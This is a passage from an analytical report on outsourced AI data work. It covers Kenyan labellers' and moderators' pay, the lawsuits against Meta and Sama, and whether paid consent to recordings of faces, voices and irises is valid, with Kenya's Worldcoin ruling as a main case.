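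- In Kenya, GIZ describes fixed-term contracts that employers deliberately time to end before workers qualify for regular employment benefits.

The Kenyan practice shows that a worker can have an employer and a contract, and be covered by a labour code, but still miss much of the protection the code offers.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

In 2021, OpenAI hired Sama to help build a filter that would keep descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and other harmful material out of ChatGPT. Sama's workers in Kenya read and labelled passages of such text to train the filter. Business Today reports that OpenAI signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. The labellers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to Time's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (2023), which drew on payslips, internal documents and interviews with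 four employees.

The workers therefore took home between 11 and 16 cents of each dollar that OpenAI paid. Sama had to pay for offices, supervisors, quality checks, counselling and payroll taxes out of the rest, and nobody outside the company knows how much profit remained. These figures also understate the workers' share, because they compare a price before tax with pay after tax.

Wages were a small part of what OpenAI paid Sama. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Another $2 an hour would have at least doubled every labeller's pay and cost OpenAI $32,000 plus any extra payroll taxes. When Time published its report, OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $29 billion. But paying Sama a higher rate would not by itself have raised wages, because Sama set them. OpenAI would have had to write a wage into the contract. Its spokesperson told Time that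 Sama managed pay and mental health support.

OpenAI also seems to have saved less than the pay gap implies. GIZ compares the Kenyans' pay of under $2 an hour with the roughly $15 an hour that American contractors earned for similar work on ChatGPT, a gap of more than sevenfold. But OpenAI paid Sama a full price of $12.50 an hour, and Sama's costs and margin took up much of the difference in pay. An American vendor would have added its own costs to the $15 wage, so OpenAI probably still paid less in Kenya, but nowhere near seven times less.

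Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* quotes a labeller who told Time about the work, "That was torture". Time reports that Sama pulled out of its OpenAI projects in February 2022, eight months ahead of schedule, because the material was so traumatic. OpenAI said workers could have counselling and refuse assignments without penalty.

Sama's pay has changed since 2021. In August 2025 the company raised its lowest monthly salary in Kenya from 30,120 to 30,805 shillings (about $238), or between $1.20 and $1.40 an hour for a 40- to 45-hour week. This is a company-wide minimum, while the 2021 figures were actual pay on one project, so the two do not show a trend. But the lowest-paid staff were still earning well under $2 an hour. By comparison, Objectways was paying a little over $2 an hour in 2026 for videos of housework in India.

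### Contractors in rich countries

A company can avoid employing its data workers without going abroad. Neither the French platform workers nor the freelancers behind the European complaints about Outlier had employment contracts. In the United States, Uber offers its drivers small paid tasks such as recording their voices and uploading images, and in September 2025 it began a similar pilot in 12 Indian cities. Drivers in both countries can do the work as contractors.

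Location still matters a great deal because it determines what else a worker can rely on. A French platform worker with another job can ignore a badly paid task. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, notes that the same platform work can be a side income for women in informal jobs and the main livelihood of highly educated people whose country's economy has collapsed.

Workers in rich countries may also have more room to organise, though this varies. In 2024 the Alphabet Workers Union won an agreement for staff whom the outsourcing firm Accenture supplies to Google. GIZ reports that the agreement guarantees remote work and at least six weeks of severance pay, and bans invasive digital monitoring. Sama adopted a policy supporting freedom of association, but had not recognised any independent union by late 2025. Its workers told Fairwork that they feared losing their jobs if they spoke up.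 However, GIZ also reports that hundreds of Google's outsourced workers lost their jobs after protesting over pay and insecurity.

Classifying data workers as employees would help those on platforms most. It would do little for Sama's staff, who were already employees and earned more than the Kenyan minimum wage. For their pay to rise, Kenya would have to raise its minimum wage or clients would have to demand better wages from their vendors.

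### The argument from local wages

Defenders of offshored data work say that it should be judged against the other jobs people could get, and this argument has considerable merit. BigDATAwire reports that Sama said in 2023 that its Kenyan staff earned between $210 and $323 a month, which the company described as more than double the minimum wage and above a living wage. The same article cites a 2018 BBC estimate that about three quarters of Sama's workers in Kenya lived in Kibera, a Nairobi slum where half the population was unemployed. Fairwork confirmed that Sama paid reliably, on time and above the legal minimum. It also found that staff on fixed-term contracts had paid leave and private health insurance, which many jobs in Nairobi do not offer.

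Workers' organisations want the jobs to continue. Pidoux and colleagues, five of whom are members of the moderators' union, write that data workers object to the conditions, not the work itself. Otieno wants Kenya to treat outsourcing firms as part of the country's infrastructure, like tea factories. A client that leaves because of bad publicity can harm workers more than one that stays and pays badly, as happened when people lost their jobs at Sama in 2026.

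The claim about a living wage is weaker than the one about the minimum wage. Sama said it used an established method for estimating living costs, but Fairwork found that Sama had left dependants out of the food budget, and food is usually a poor household's largest expense. Sama's lowest salaries were below independent estimates that include dependants. Some workers in Kenya and Uganda told Fairwork that they lived "hand to mouth" or relied on loans. Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers, largely recruited through unions and social media, because Sama refused to give it access to its sites or let it survey the whole company. Critical workers may therefore be over-represented.

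Comparisons with average pay are weaker evidence for the critics than they seem, because high earners pull the average up and many Kenyans work informally for much less. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 47 of the 58 people who answered the question on pay earned $500 a month or less, against a Kenyan average of $590. Pay should be compared with what these workers could earn elsewhere, which nobody has measured. Those earnings may be well above the minimum wage, since GIZ describes many data workers as graduates who could not find suitable work.

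A monthly wage is also a poor guide to yearly income. Someone on Sama's lowest salary who is benched without pay for three months of the year earns an average of about $179 a month, a quarter less than the salary. In Fairwork's interviews, workers said that fear of being benched made them work longer hours and keep quiet about problems. The firm can adjust quickly to a client's demand because the workers carry much of the risk.

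Work with disturbing material may be unacceptable even if it pays more than the local alternatives. In the union's survey, 54 of the 63 people who answered a question about problems at work reported high emotional stress, and 47 reported a lack of psychological support. Most of them were former moderators, so these figures are weak evidence about people who draw boxes around cars. For jobs that involve disturbing material, a fair comparison would include the cost of treatment and time off work. According to GIZ, some former moderators pay for therapy themselves. In Indonesia, mental health breaks lower workers' productivity scores unless they make up the time with unpaid overtime.

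People also accept risks because they need the money. Some Venezuelans whom Tubaro and colleagues interviewed sold sets of selfies for face-recognition datasets at $3 to $5 a set and worried about where the photos would end up.

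## What happens when data workers abroad sue the client?

Since 2022, outsourced workers in Kenya have been trying in court to hold Meta, as well as its vendor, responsible for their working conditions. Kenyan judges have refused to drop Meta from the cases before trial, but no final judgment has determined whether it owes the workers anything. Meanwhile, much of the work has moved elsewhere, and Sama, the vendor that employed them, is in liquidation.

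The people suing were content moderators, who decided which posts stayed on Facebook rather than producing training data. But moderators and data workers are in much the same legal position, since Sama employed both in Nairobi for clients abroad, and moderators' decisions can serve as labels for training automatic filters. The moderators' cases are therefore the best available guide to how a Kenyan court would treat labellers who sued an AI developer. The workers also see a common cause. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes moderators for Meta, TikTok and ChatGPT making demands of the technology companies.

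### Daniel Motaung's suit

Sama brought Daniel Motaung from South Africa to Nairobi to moderate Facebook posts. In May 2022 he sued Sama and two Meta companies, the American parent and its Irish subsidiary, on behalf of himself and other moderators. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists human trafficking, irregular pay, inadequate mental health support and union busting among his allegations. Sama answered that it had dismissed him lawfully and that a foreigner living outside Kenya had no standing to sue there.

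Meta asked the labour court to remove it from the case, arguing that Kenya's constitution did not apply to a foreign company that did no business there. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused on a narrow ground. He found that Motaung should have asked for the court's permission before serving papers on companies abroad, but let him correct the mistake. Motaung received permission in January 2024, 20 months after filing the suit.

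### The redundancies of 2023

In January 2023 Sama told its Facebook moderators in Nairobi that it was cutting all of their roughly 260 jobs. Majorel, an outsourcing firm based in Luxembourg, was to take over the work. In March a group of moderators sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, and the group soon grew to about 185. They claimed that the redundancy was a sham, carried out in retaliation for Motaung's suit, and that Majorel had agreed not to hire anyone who had worked through Sama.

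Meta again objected that a Kenyan court could not hear the case against it. Justice Nduma Nderi rejected the objection on 20 April 2023 in *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), published by Kenya Law. He reasoned that the court was acting within its territory because the violations had allegedly happened in Kenya, in a workspace that Meta provided, and that it did not matter whether the workspace was physical or virtual. He also held that someone who controls a person's work can violate that person's constitutional rights without having a contract with them.

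In June another judge, Byram Ongaya, went much further and found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer. Mc Laughlin (2023) reports in *Kenyan Employment Court rules that Meta must provide psychological care* that Ongaya reached this finding because Meta set their work and performance standards. He ordered Meta and Sama to halt the redundancies and provide proper psychiatric care in place of "wellness counselling". He also barred Meta from using Majorel or anyone else to moderate posts for eastern and southern Africa unless the existing moderators kept their jobs.

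Meta agreed in August 2023 to settle the dispute through mediation by a former chief justice, Willy Mutunga. The talks collapsed in October. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the other side of stalling by repeatedly asking for extensions. In December the labour court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt.

### What the Court of Appeal decided

Meta appealed against the early rulings in both cases. Its lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the two Meta companies were registered in Delaware and Ireland, and that imposing Kenyan law on them would violate the sovereignty of other states. She added that Sama, a Kenyan company, accepted that it was the employer. Mutemi replied that Facebook had millions of users in Kenya, earned revenue from them and paid the country's digital services tax. She cited an Australian ruling that the American games company Valve did business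 in Australia because it had many paying customers there.

The judges dismissed both appeals on 20 September 2024 without choosing between these arguments. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), published by Kenya Law, they reasoned that a court can throw out a case early on a pure point of law only if it assumes that the facts the claimants allege are true. Meta disputed the facts, including whether it did business in Kenya, whether the violations took place there and whether it employed the moderators. "Contested matters of fact are best resolved in a full hearing," the judges wrote. These were all questions of evidence, and Meta had filed no sworn statement to support its application to leave Motaung's case.

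The Kenyan ruling in the moderators' case requires Meta to defend itself at a trial, where it can still argue that it does no business in Kenya and never employed the moderators. Press reports often overstate this as a ruling that Kenyan courts have jurisdiction over Meta.

On the same day, the judges set aside Ongaya's orders because he had issued final orders at a preliminary stage, as NTV Kenya's *Court of Appeal rules Meta can be sued in Kenyan courts* reports. Kenya Law's *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024) contains the companies' complaints about how he reached them. He had struck out the sworn statements of Meta and Majorel over formal defects, so he found that Meta was the employer without much of the defence's evidence. Many accounts still cite this finding, including Nothias's, which does not mention the reversal. The finding no longer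 binds anyone, though a trial could reach the same conclusion on fuller evidence.

### The position in December 2026

Nderi was due to deliver rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them without setting a new date. In allAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026), Naftali Wambalo, one of the moderators, complains of the delay in the "hearing and determination" of their petition, which suggests that the full trial had not yet taken place. There is no public sign of a ruling since, and both cases appear undecided more than four and a half years after Motaung sued. In the United States, by comparison, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay its moderators $52 million, less than two years after the first of them sued.

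Sources disagree about how much money is at stake. The news agency AP reported that the 185 moderators were seeking $1.6 billion. But AP may have confused their case with a separate Kenyan suit, in which, according to Nothias, victims of hateful Facebook posts in Ethiopia want a fund of 1.6 billion. Majorel's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the moderators wanted one million shillings each, about $7,800, which would come to roughly $1.4 million for the whole group.

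Former moderators are seeking far more per person in a newer suit. In August 2026, 30 of them sued Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million), according to Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of them accuses the companies of abuse, intimidation and dismissing anyone who did not comply. The medical evidence has also grown since the early hearings, when Sama's lawyer could point out that the moderators had produced only one medical report, for insomnia. A Shopifreaks newsletter item, *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026), mentions claims of severe post-traumatic stress, depression and anxiety among 140 former moderators.

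If the moderators win, they may have an easier time collecting from Meta than European regulators have had with Clearview, because California, where Meta has its headquarters, generally recognises foreign judgments that award compensation but not those that impose fines. Meta could still argue in California that the Kenyan court had no jurisdiction over it.

### Would the same reasoning protect data labellers?

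Foxglove (2023), a British non-profit that supports the moderators' cases, argued that if the main trial confirmed Ongaya's ruling, companies such as TikTok and OpenAI could no longer use their vendors to avoid responsibility. Whether the ruling would apply to labellers depends on how much the client controls their work.

The moderators say they worked in Meta's own software, which sent them posts, timed their work on each one and measured their performance. They say these measurements affected their pay and that Meta wrote the rules they applied. A labeller who works in an AI developer's own tool, under its guidelines and accuracy targets, could make nearly the same case. The case would be much weaker if the vendor used its own software and delivered finished batches. A ruling against Meta might therefore lead clients to supervise labelling less closely, which would reduce their legal risk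 without necessarily improving workers' conditions.

Labellers would also find it harder to show that the client does business in Kenya. Meta has millions of users there, but a start-up that buys labelled images may have none. Labellers suing such a client would have to rely on Nderi's other point, that the alleged violations happened in Kenya.

The suit over Facebook posts in Ethiopia shows that outsourced work can also expose a client to claims from people other than the workers. Two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to go to American courts. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court let the case go ahead. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the court based its jurisdiction on the moderation centre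 operating in Nairobi when the suit began.

That reasoning gives a company that fears such suits a motive to keep this kind of work out of Kenya. Moving the work doesn't end an existing case, but it may make the next one harder to bring.

### From Sama to Majorel and then to Ghana

Work has left Sama or Kenya several times since Motaung sued, and each time the companies' explanation competes with others.

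Sama said it made the redundancies of January 2023 because it was leaving content moderation altogether on 31 March. This is plausible, because a year earlier it had dropped its labelling work for OpenAI as too traumatic. The moderators say that Meta wanted to get rid of people who had learned their rights from Motaung's case. Sama's account explains why it stopped moderating content, but not why Majorel would pass over a trained workforce in the same city.

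Majorel argued in court that it alone set its hiring criteria, that other people could do the job, and that it had already recruited staff and begun training them. The retaliation claim would be much stronger with proof that Meta had told Majorel to exclude Sama's moderators, and only a trial is likely to produce that proof.

A later ruling in another case makes it more important to establish who employed the moderators. On 25 June 2026 the labour court found that Nokia's Kenyan subsidiary had unfairly made an employee redundant. TechCabal's *Kenya court says restructuring alone cannot justify layoffs, raising startup risks* reports that employers must now prove that a genuine operational change made the role unnecessary. Sama no longer needed the moderators after it left the business, but Meta still needed people to review the same kinds of posts.

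Ongaya's orders kept Majorel from simply taking over in Nairobi. Its lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the orders had stopped the company from moderating for Meta in Kenya and 25 other countries in the region, and called them extraterritorial. The French outsourcing group Teleperformance bought Majorel in late 2023, and Tech-ish writes that Meta's moderation work reportedly moved "quietly" to Accra, Ghana, through Teleperformance.

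Meta does not appear to have given a public reason for the move. GIZ presents it as a response to the Kenyan moderators' organising. A simpler explanation is that a court had blocked the new operation in Nairobi and Meta needed someone to review the posts. However, the order allowed Meta to continue if it kept the existing moderators, so the move was still a choice. More than 180 people are claimants in the pending case, so GIZ goes too far in saying that the move left them without recourse, but they lost their income while they waited. The move has not ended Meta's disputes, and by 2025 lawyers were preparing claims for moderators in Accra.

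Spain is a useful comparison because its labour law is strong. Telus International, a Canadian firm that moderated content for Meta in Barcelona, cut 2,062 jobs there in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. Telus agreed the redundancy terms with the main unions, but a smaller union sued Telus and Meta and calls the layoffs retaliation. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that more than half of the laid-off workers had already begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin. Meta was cutting back moderation by outside firms in several places at the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. But the case suggests that a client can drop a vendor whose workers are suing in a rich country as well as in a poor one.

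### The withdrawal of Remotasks

Scale AI closed Remotasks to Kenyan workers in March 2024 and reportedly cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan at around the same time. It gave little explanation. Because the workers were contractors, it did not have to follow the redundancy procedure that bound Sama.

Legal risk may be one reason Scale left Kenya. The Kenyan rulings of 2023 had shown that a foreign company could face a labour suit over work done through an intermediary, and Remotasks workers had complained publicly about pay. But Nigeria and Pakistan had no comparable rulings, so Kenya's courts alone would not explain Scale's exits from those countries. Fraud is another possible reason, since people on such platforms sometimes rent out accounts or hide their location. A third is that demand was shifting from simple labelling towards written answers from specialists, whom Scale recruits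 through Outlier. The evidence that Scale left Kenya to escape its labour law is weaker than the evidence about Meta's moderators, who had a suit under way.

### The smart glasses footage and the end of Sama

Sama's largest layoffs came after press reports that its staff in Nairobi had seen intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. According to Shopifreaks, Meta paused its work with Sama in March 2026 after the allegations. On 16 April Sama announced 1,108 redundancies. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said that Meta had formally ended a major contract and that Sama had tried and failed to keep the work. Sama's country head, Annepeace Alwala, called such changes standard in the industry.

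According to the redundancy tracker LayoffCheck's *Sama Layoffs*, the contract was for labelling data, including tasks connected with the glasses. Neither the tracker nor the newsletter is a strong source, but their accounts are consistent. This episode therefore concerns training data directly, unlike the moderators' cases.

The timing suggests that the press reports probably contributed to Meta's decision, but it is unclear how. Meta may have concluded that Sama could not keep footage confidential, wanted to be seen to act, or been unwilling to keep a vendor whose staff talked to journalists. Tech-ish raises other possibilities, such as automation or a move to another vendor or country. Whatever the reason, more than a thousand people lost their jobs after some of their colleagues revealed a privacy problem that Meta had created by sending Sama the footage. Other labellers may now be more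 reluctant to speak up.

In April, Sama said it would continue its core business of labelling data and evaluating models (TechCabal, *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends*). Seven months later it was liquidating and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Four years of litigation must have been expensive, but Sama had also just lost a client whose work supported over a thousand jobs, and it has an interest in blaming the people who sued it.

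Opponents of the litigation can argue that it helped to destroy an employer that paid above the minimum wage. The moderators' supporters can answer that the employer's liquidation shows why the client has to be liable as well. In November, the Oversight Lab, an African group that campaigns for accountability in the technology industry, called for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports the group's argument that workers are left chasing a contractor.

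### Pressure on Kenya's law

Kenya's government wants outsourcing jobs, and the suits against Meta threaten that aim. The 2024 bill would shield foreign clients by making the local outsourcing firm answer for its workers' employment claims. In December 2024 President William Ruto told a public meeting that the law had already changed and that nobody would take the outsourcing companies to court again. His statement may be why GIZ treated the bill as law, but there is no sign that Parliament has passed it.

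If the bill had been in force in 2023, the moderators might have been able to sue only Sama, which is now in liquidation. But the bill might not have stopped them entirely, because their case is a petition under Kenya's constitution, which an ordinary act of Parliament cannot override. Nderi also held that a company can violate constitutional rights without being a party to the employment contract. Labellers with a simpler claim, such as unpaid overtime, would have more to lose from the bill.

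There is a reasonable argument for the bill, because making foreign clients liable for a vendor's conduct gives them a reason to avoid Kenya, and workers cannot benefit from protections attached to jobs that have moved to Accra. But the bill would also remove a client's main reason to care how its vendor treats workers, and a neighbouring country could copy it within a year and cancel out the advantage. Gathimba writes that the government has effectively taken Meta's side.

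By contrast, a Kenyan judge ruled in June 2026 that outsourced workers may join trade unions and benefit from collective agreements at the workplace (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). The national union federation COTU, which welcomed the decision, is also an interested party in the moderators' case against Meta.

The ruling should help most where outsourced staff work alongside a client's own unionised employees, as in a factory. Data workers usually sit in the vendor's office, and the client may have no staff in Kenya, let alone a collective agreement. The workers would first have to win union recognition from the vendor, which Sama's workers had not managed by late 2025. Even then, the vendor could bargain only over what the client pays it, and the client could still move the contract to a country where nobody had organised.

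## Is consent valid when people are paid to record their faces, voices and movements?

Data protection law gives people who make recordings for AI some control over those recordings, which a wage claim usually does not. Payment does not automatically cancel that control. Most data laws let people consent in return for money, but much paid recording fails to meet one of the other conditions for consent.

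### Four conditions

The GDPR and the data protection acts of Kenya, Brazil and India word the test for valid consent differently, but all require that consent be free, specific and informed, and that the person be able to withdraw it.

Consent is freely given if the person can refuse without suffering for it. Payment complicates this, because anyone who refuses loses the money. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board does not rule out all incentives, but it expects the company to show that the person still had a real choice. Requests from an employer are especially hard to refuse. The Board gives the example of a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office, where the employees' consent can be valid if anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere and is not penalised.

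Consent is specific when it covers a stated purpose. Kenya's regulations require separate consent for each use, as Justice Roselyne Aburili stressed in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), a High Court of Kenya judgment about iris scans. Vendors that film people before finding buyers will struggle to meet this condition, because they cannot yet say who will use the footage or for what.

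Aburili also set out what people must know for their consent to be informed: what data the company collects and why, how it will use and share the data, what could go wrong, and that they can change their minds. A signature on a form that omits these things is weak evidence of informed consent.

Of the conditions for valid consent, the ability to withdraw it is the hardest to meet in AI training. A company can delete a clip, but a model already trained on it usually keeps what it learned. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful, so someone who withdraws after training has finished may gain little.

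A vendor can also try to rely on a contract instead of consent. The GDPR and Kenya's act both allow a company to use data when a contract with the person requires it, and a vendor could say that its contract to buy the recording meets this condition. The person would then have no consent to withdraw. This argument works better for storing and checking a recording than for selling it to companies the person has never heard of. Under the GDPR, it also fails for biometric data that identifies someone, such as an iris scan, but ordinary video of hands at work is not in that category.

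### First-person video in India

Thousands of Indians now film their own work to train robots. They include homemakers in Chennai and textile workers in Tamil Nadu (Business Today, 2026), and some of the filming takes place in specially designed studios (Gulf News, *From kitchens to factories*). According to Yang, reporting for CNN, robot makers need vast amounts of this footage to build a robot that can work in shops, offices and homes.

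Kava and Sigamany (2026) report in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* that Instawork, a San Francisco staffing company with more than seven million workers in its network, sent representatives through a market in east Bengaluru in May 2026. They offered to pay tailors, vegetable sellers and shopkeepers to work as usual with an iPhone strapped to their heads. An employee said the project would run for three months in several Indian cities. When the reporters met Nagraj, who owns a small grocery shop, he had worn the camera for five days and been paid for two.

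The market vendors knew far more than the tailors whom Egolab filmed near Delhi. Instawork's representatives told them that the footage would train robots, and several said they had also heard that the robots might one day do their jobs. But the vendors received no contract or anything else in writing, so they cannot show which uses they agreed to, how long the company may keep the footage or whom to contact if they want it deleted. India's older rules are little help because they require written consent only for sensitive data, which probably doesn't include a video of someone stacking shelves. Once the consent provisions of the new act start in 2027, the company will have to prove that it gave notice and obtained consent.

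Nagraj works for himself, so he could at least say no. Refusing is harder for factory workers. IBTimes UK's *Indian Factory Workers Wear GoPros to Train AI Robots* (2026) reports that some of them did not know the footage would train machines. Little has been published about what happens to workers who refuse. The best evidence comes from the Delhi factories, where supervisors kept telling workers to put the cameras back on. This pressure would fail the test in the European office example. A factory could pass it fairly easily by putting the camera on someone else and letting the worker who refused keep her usual machine and pay.

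A factory owner might try to rely on the new Indian act, which waives the need for consent when data is used for employment purposes. That argument would be weak, because the footage serves the robot maker and has nothing to do with managing staff.

People who are free to refuse recording seem more likely to be paid for it. Nagireddy Sriramyachandra can stop filming her housework whenever she likes, and she earns a little over two dollars an hour. The Delhi tailors, whose supervisors decided for them, got only a drink. Two cases are too few to prove a pattern, but collectors have much more reason to pay people who can refuse than people whose employer has already agreed on their behalf.

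### People in the frame who agreed to nothing

Nagraj's camera also records customers paying at the counter. Other cameras record children in kitchens and colleagues at the next sewing machine. None of these people is paid, and few can know where the footage is going. If they are recognisable, data law normally protects them as much as the person wearing the camera. Under India's new act, the company will need each customer's consent or another legal ground, and for anyone under 18 it will need verifiable consent from a parent.

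Nobody can collect consent from every shopper in a crowded market, but the company could blur faces and remove voices before it stores the footage. If nobody can then identify the bystanders, the footage is no longer their personal data. The company could also film where there are no bystanders, such as in private Airbnb flats in Bengaluru, where Instawork offers similar work. A rented flat has less of the clutter and interruption that robot developers want from a real market, so the footage is somewhat less useful to them.

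Consent law does not protect the people whose jobs the robot may take. A tailor who agrees to wear a camera helps build a machine that will compete with every tailor, including those who refused. Data law treats consent as one person's decision about her own data, so the other tailors have no say. Some of those who film are relaxed about the robots. "I may get a robot myself in the future," Sriramyachandra told AFP in a report published by Dawn (2026).

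### Marketplaces for voices, calls and likenesses

Online marketplaces put their terms in writing, but sellers can give up far more than they expect. Neon, an American app that became popular in September 2025, paid people to let it record their phone calls, which it sold to AI companies. It offered 30 cents a minute for calls between two of its users, and up to $30 a day for calls to other people. In return, users gave Neon a "worldwide, exclusive, irrevocable" licence that it could pass on to others. The contract did not let users withdraw the licence if they changed their minds. Neon went offline within days of becoming popular, after journalists found a flaw that exposed users' phone numbers, recordings and transcripts.

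Neon said it recorded only its user's side of a call unless both people had the app. This keeps the other person's voice out of the recording, but not necessarily their private information. Someone who says "I'm so sorry, when does the chemotherapy start?" has disclosed a friend's illness in a recording that is for sale.

A licence is separate from data protection consent, so calling the licence "irrevocable" cannot cancel a legal right to withdraw consent. A seller in Lyon whose recordings fall under the GDPR could withdraw her consent whatever the terms said, unless the company could justify its use of the recordings on another basis. A seller in Ohio who accepted the same terms would generally have only the contract, so the licence could be permanent for her.

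Licences with an end date can also go wrong. The British actor Connor Yeates signed a three-year contract with Synthesia, a London company that makes talking avatars, for about £4,000. His avatar then appeared in a video promoting Burkina Faso's military ruler. The contract limited how long Synthesia could use his face, but he had no control over what its customers made his avatar say, or in which country. When a licence expires, that does not remove videos that people have already copied and shared.

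Limits on use protect people only if the buyer respects them. The American voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage sold recordings through the freelance site Fiverr for $1,200 and $400. They say the buyers promised to use the recordings only for research or internal tests. The buyers turned out to work for Lovo, a Californian company that sells AI voices, and the actors say they later came across clones of their voices. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their copyright claims but let them pursue Lovo for breach of contract and under New York's consumer and likeness laws. If their account is right, Lovo had their consent for one purpose and used the recordings for another, which the "specific" condition is meant to prevent.

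The same problem was worse for Venezuelans who sold selfies for face-recognition datasets, because they had less money and no local court could act against the buyers.

### World in Kenya

The most detailed court ruling on paid consent concerns World, known as Worldcoin until 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it in 2019. World scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to prove that an account belongs to a unique person. The scans were not mainly used to train AI models, but paying people for them raises the same legal question as paying to record their faces.

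World offered Kenyans 25 of its own crypto tokens for a scan. The tokens were worth about $50 according to the court papers, or about $60 according to JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023). By August 2023 more than 350,000 Kenyans had signed up, according to Fortune (2023). Large crowds queued at a Nairobi conference centre, and the government suspended the project.

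World's structure spread responsibility across several countries. Tools for Humanity, the company behind it, had an American parent and a German subsidiary. A foundation in the Cayman Islands and another company in the British Virgin Islands issued the tokens or ran parts of the project, and a Kenyan firm helped to operate the Orbs. The American and German companies registered with Kenya's data regulator as controllers, but the Cayman and British Virgin Islands entities never did. The groups that took World to court also complained that its privacy policy sent disputes to arbitration outside Kenya.

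The regulator had started asking questions in 2022, long before the crowds. In June 2022 it told the American company to restrict its processing until it showed a lawful basis or 60 days had passed. In September the companies' lawyers replied by email that their clients would carry on processing. *Regulatory entrepreneurship's threat to digital sovereignty* (Mutung'u, Martin and Brewczyńska, 2026) treats World's conduct in Kenya as "regulatory entrepreneurship", a term for business plans that depend on changing the law, and the email fits that description well.

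Five Kenyan legal and human rights groups, including the Katiba Institute, sued. None of them had given a scan, but Aburili let them sue because the constitution allows anyone to do so in the public interest. This could matter to data workers, who may fear losing work if they sue in their own names. She also rejected World's late objection that its companies had not been properly served with court papers abroad, because their agents and lawyers in Nairobi had taken part in the case. Daniel Motaung spent 20 months on a similar dispute in his case against Meta.

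World argued that taking part was voluntary and informed, and that it had submitted and updated an assessment of the privacy risks. In May 2025 Aburili ruled against it on nearly every point:

- **Free:** The tokens could be an "irresistible incentive", especially for vulnerable people who did not know their privacy rights.
- **Specific:** World relied on one consent for several kinds of processing.
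- **Informed:** It gave vague information and did not properly explain the risks. Orb operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on users' behalf.
- **Other breaches:** World had no adequate risk assessment, and sent the data abroad without showing that it would be protected there.

The judge ordered World to delete the scans within seven days, under the regulator's supervision, but the deletion took much longer. Nation's *Worldcoin* (2025) reports that by November 2025 Kenyan officials had travelled to Germany to oversee it. On 20 January 2026 the regulator announced that Tools for Humanity had deleted all the biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) adds that this followed a compliance audit. The Katiba Institute welcomed the deletion.

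The deletion therefore appears to be real, although the only public evidence is the regulator's statement. Nation reports that the data was in Germany and other countries, while CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says that Worldcoin stored it on Amazon servers in South Africa. Both could be true at different times. The order covered only the scans and did not mention any software that World might have trained on them.

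Kenya got more compliance from World than European regulators have from Clearview. World had agents and lawyers in Nairobi, and it hopes to return, which gives it a reason to obey. *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026) reports that prosecutors had also closed a criminal inquiry into the company without charges.

Brazil's data regulator provisionally reached a similar view of the payments. In January 2025 it ordered World to stop paying for scans. In its notice, carried by Mercado&Consumo, the regulator called the processing particularly serious because people could not have their biometric data deleted or effectively withdraw their consent. World responded that it did not store any personal data, including biometrics, according to Biometric Update.

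In March World asked to resume, proposing to release the tokens gradually through a separate small app that users would have to install themselves. It also wanted to use fraud prevention instead of consent as its legal ground. The regulator's director Iagê Miola rejected both ideas. Miola (2025), in *Voto nº 11/2025/DIR-IM/CD*, reasons that people would still receive money for their irises, and that World had been ordered to end the payment, not to separate it from the scan. Miola also thought that a company should not be able to drop consent as its legal ground while the validity of that consent was under investigation, because people would lose their right to withdraw it. The board upheld the ban on 6 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Board of Directors of the National Data Protection Authority upheld order*.

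### Does payment invalidate a poor person's consent?

Some argue that payment undermines consent when people need the money. Brazil's regulator argued that payment weighs more heavily on people who are vulnerable or short of money, and Kenya's said in 2023 that the token offer "borders on inducement". Another argument is that fifty dollars buys many more consents in Nairobi than in Zurich, so a company that pays the same everywhere will collect data most cheaply from the people who find it hardest to refuse. On this view, consent protects people least in the places where companies have most reason to collect data.

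There is also a strong case that payment does not invalidate consent. Nearly everyone works because they need the money, and courts do not cancel employment contracts for that reason. An offer of payment adds an option without taking any away. A rule against paying poor people for data would reduce their income, and might leave companies free to collect the same data without paying. It would also imply that poor people cannot judge their own interests, which many would find insulting. Sriramyachandra, for example, seems to understand her bargain well.

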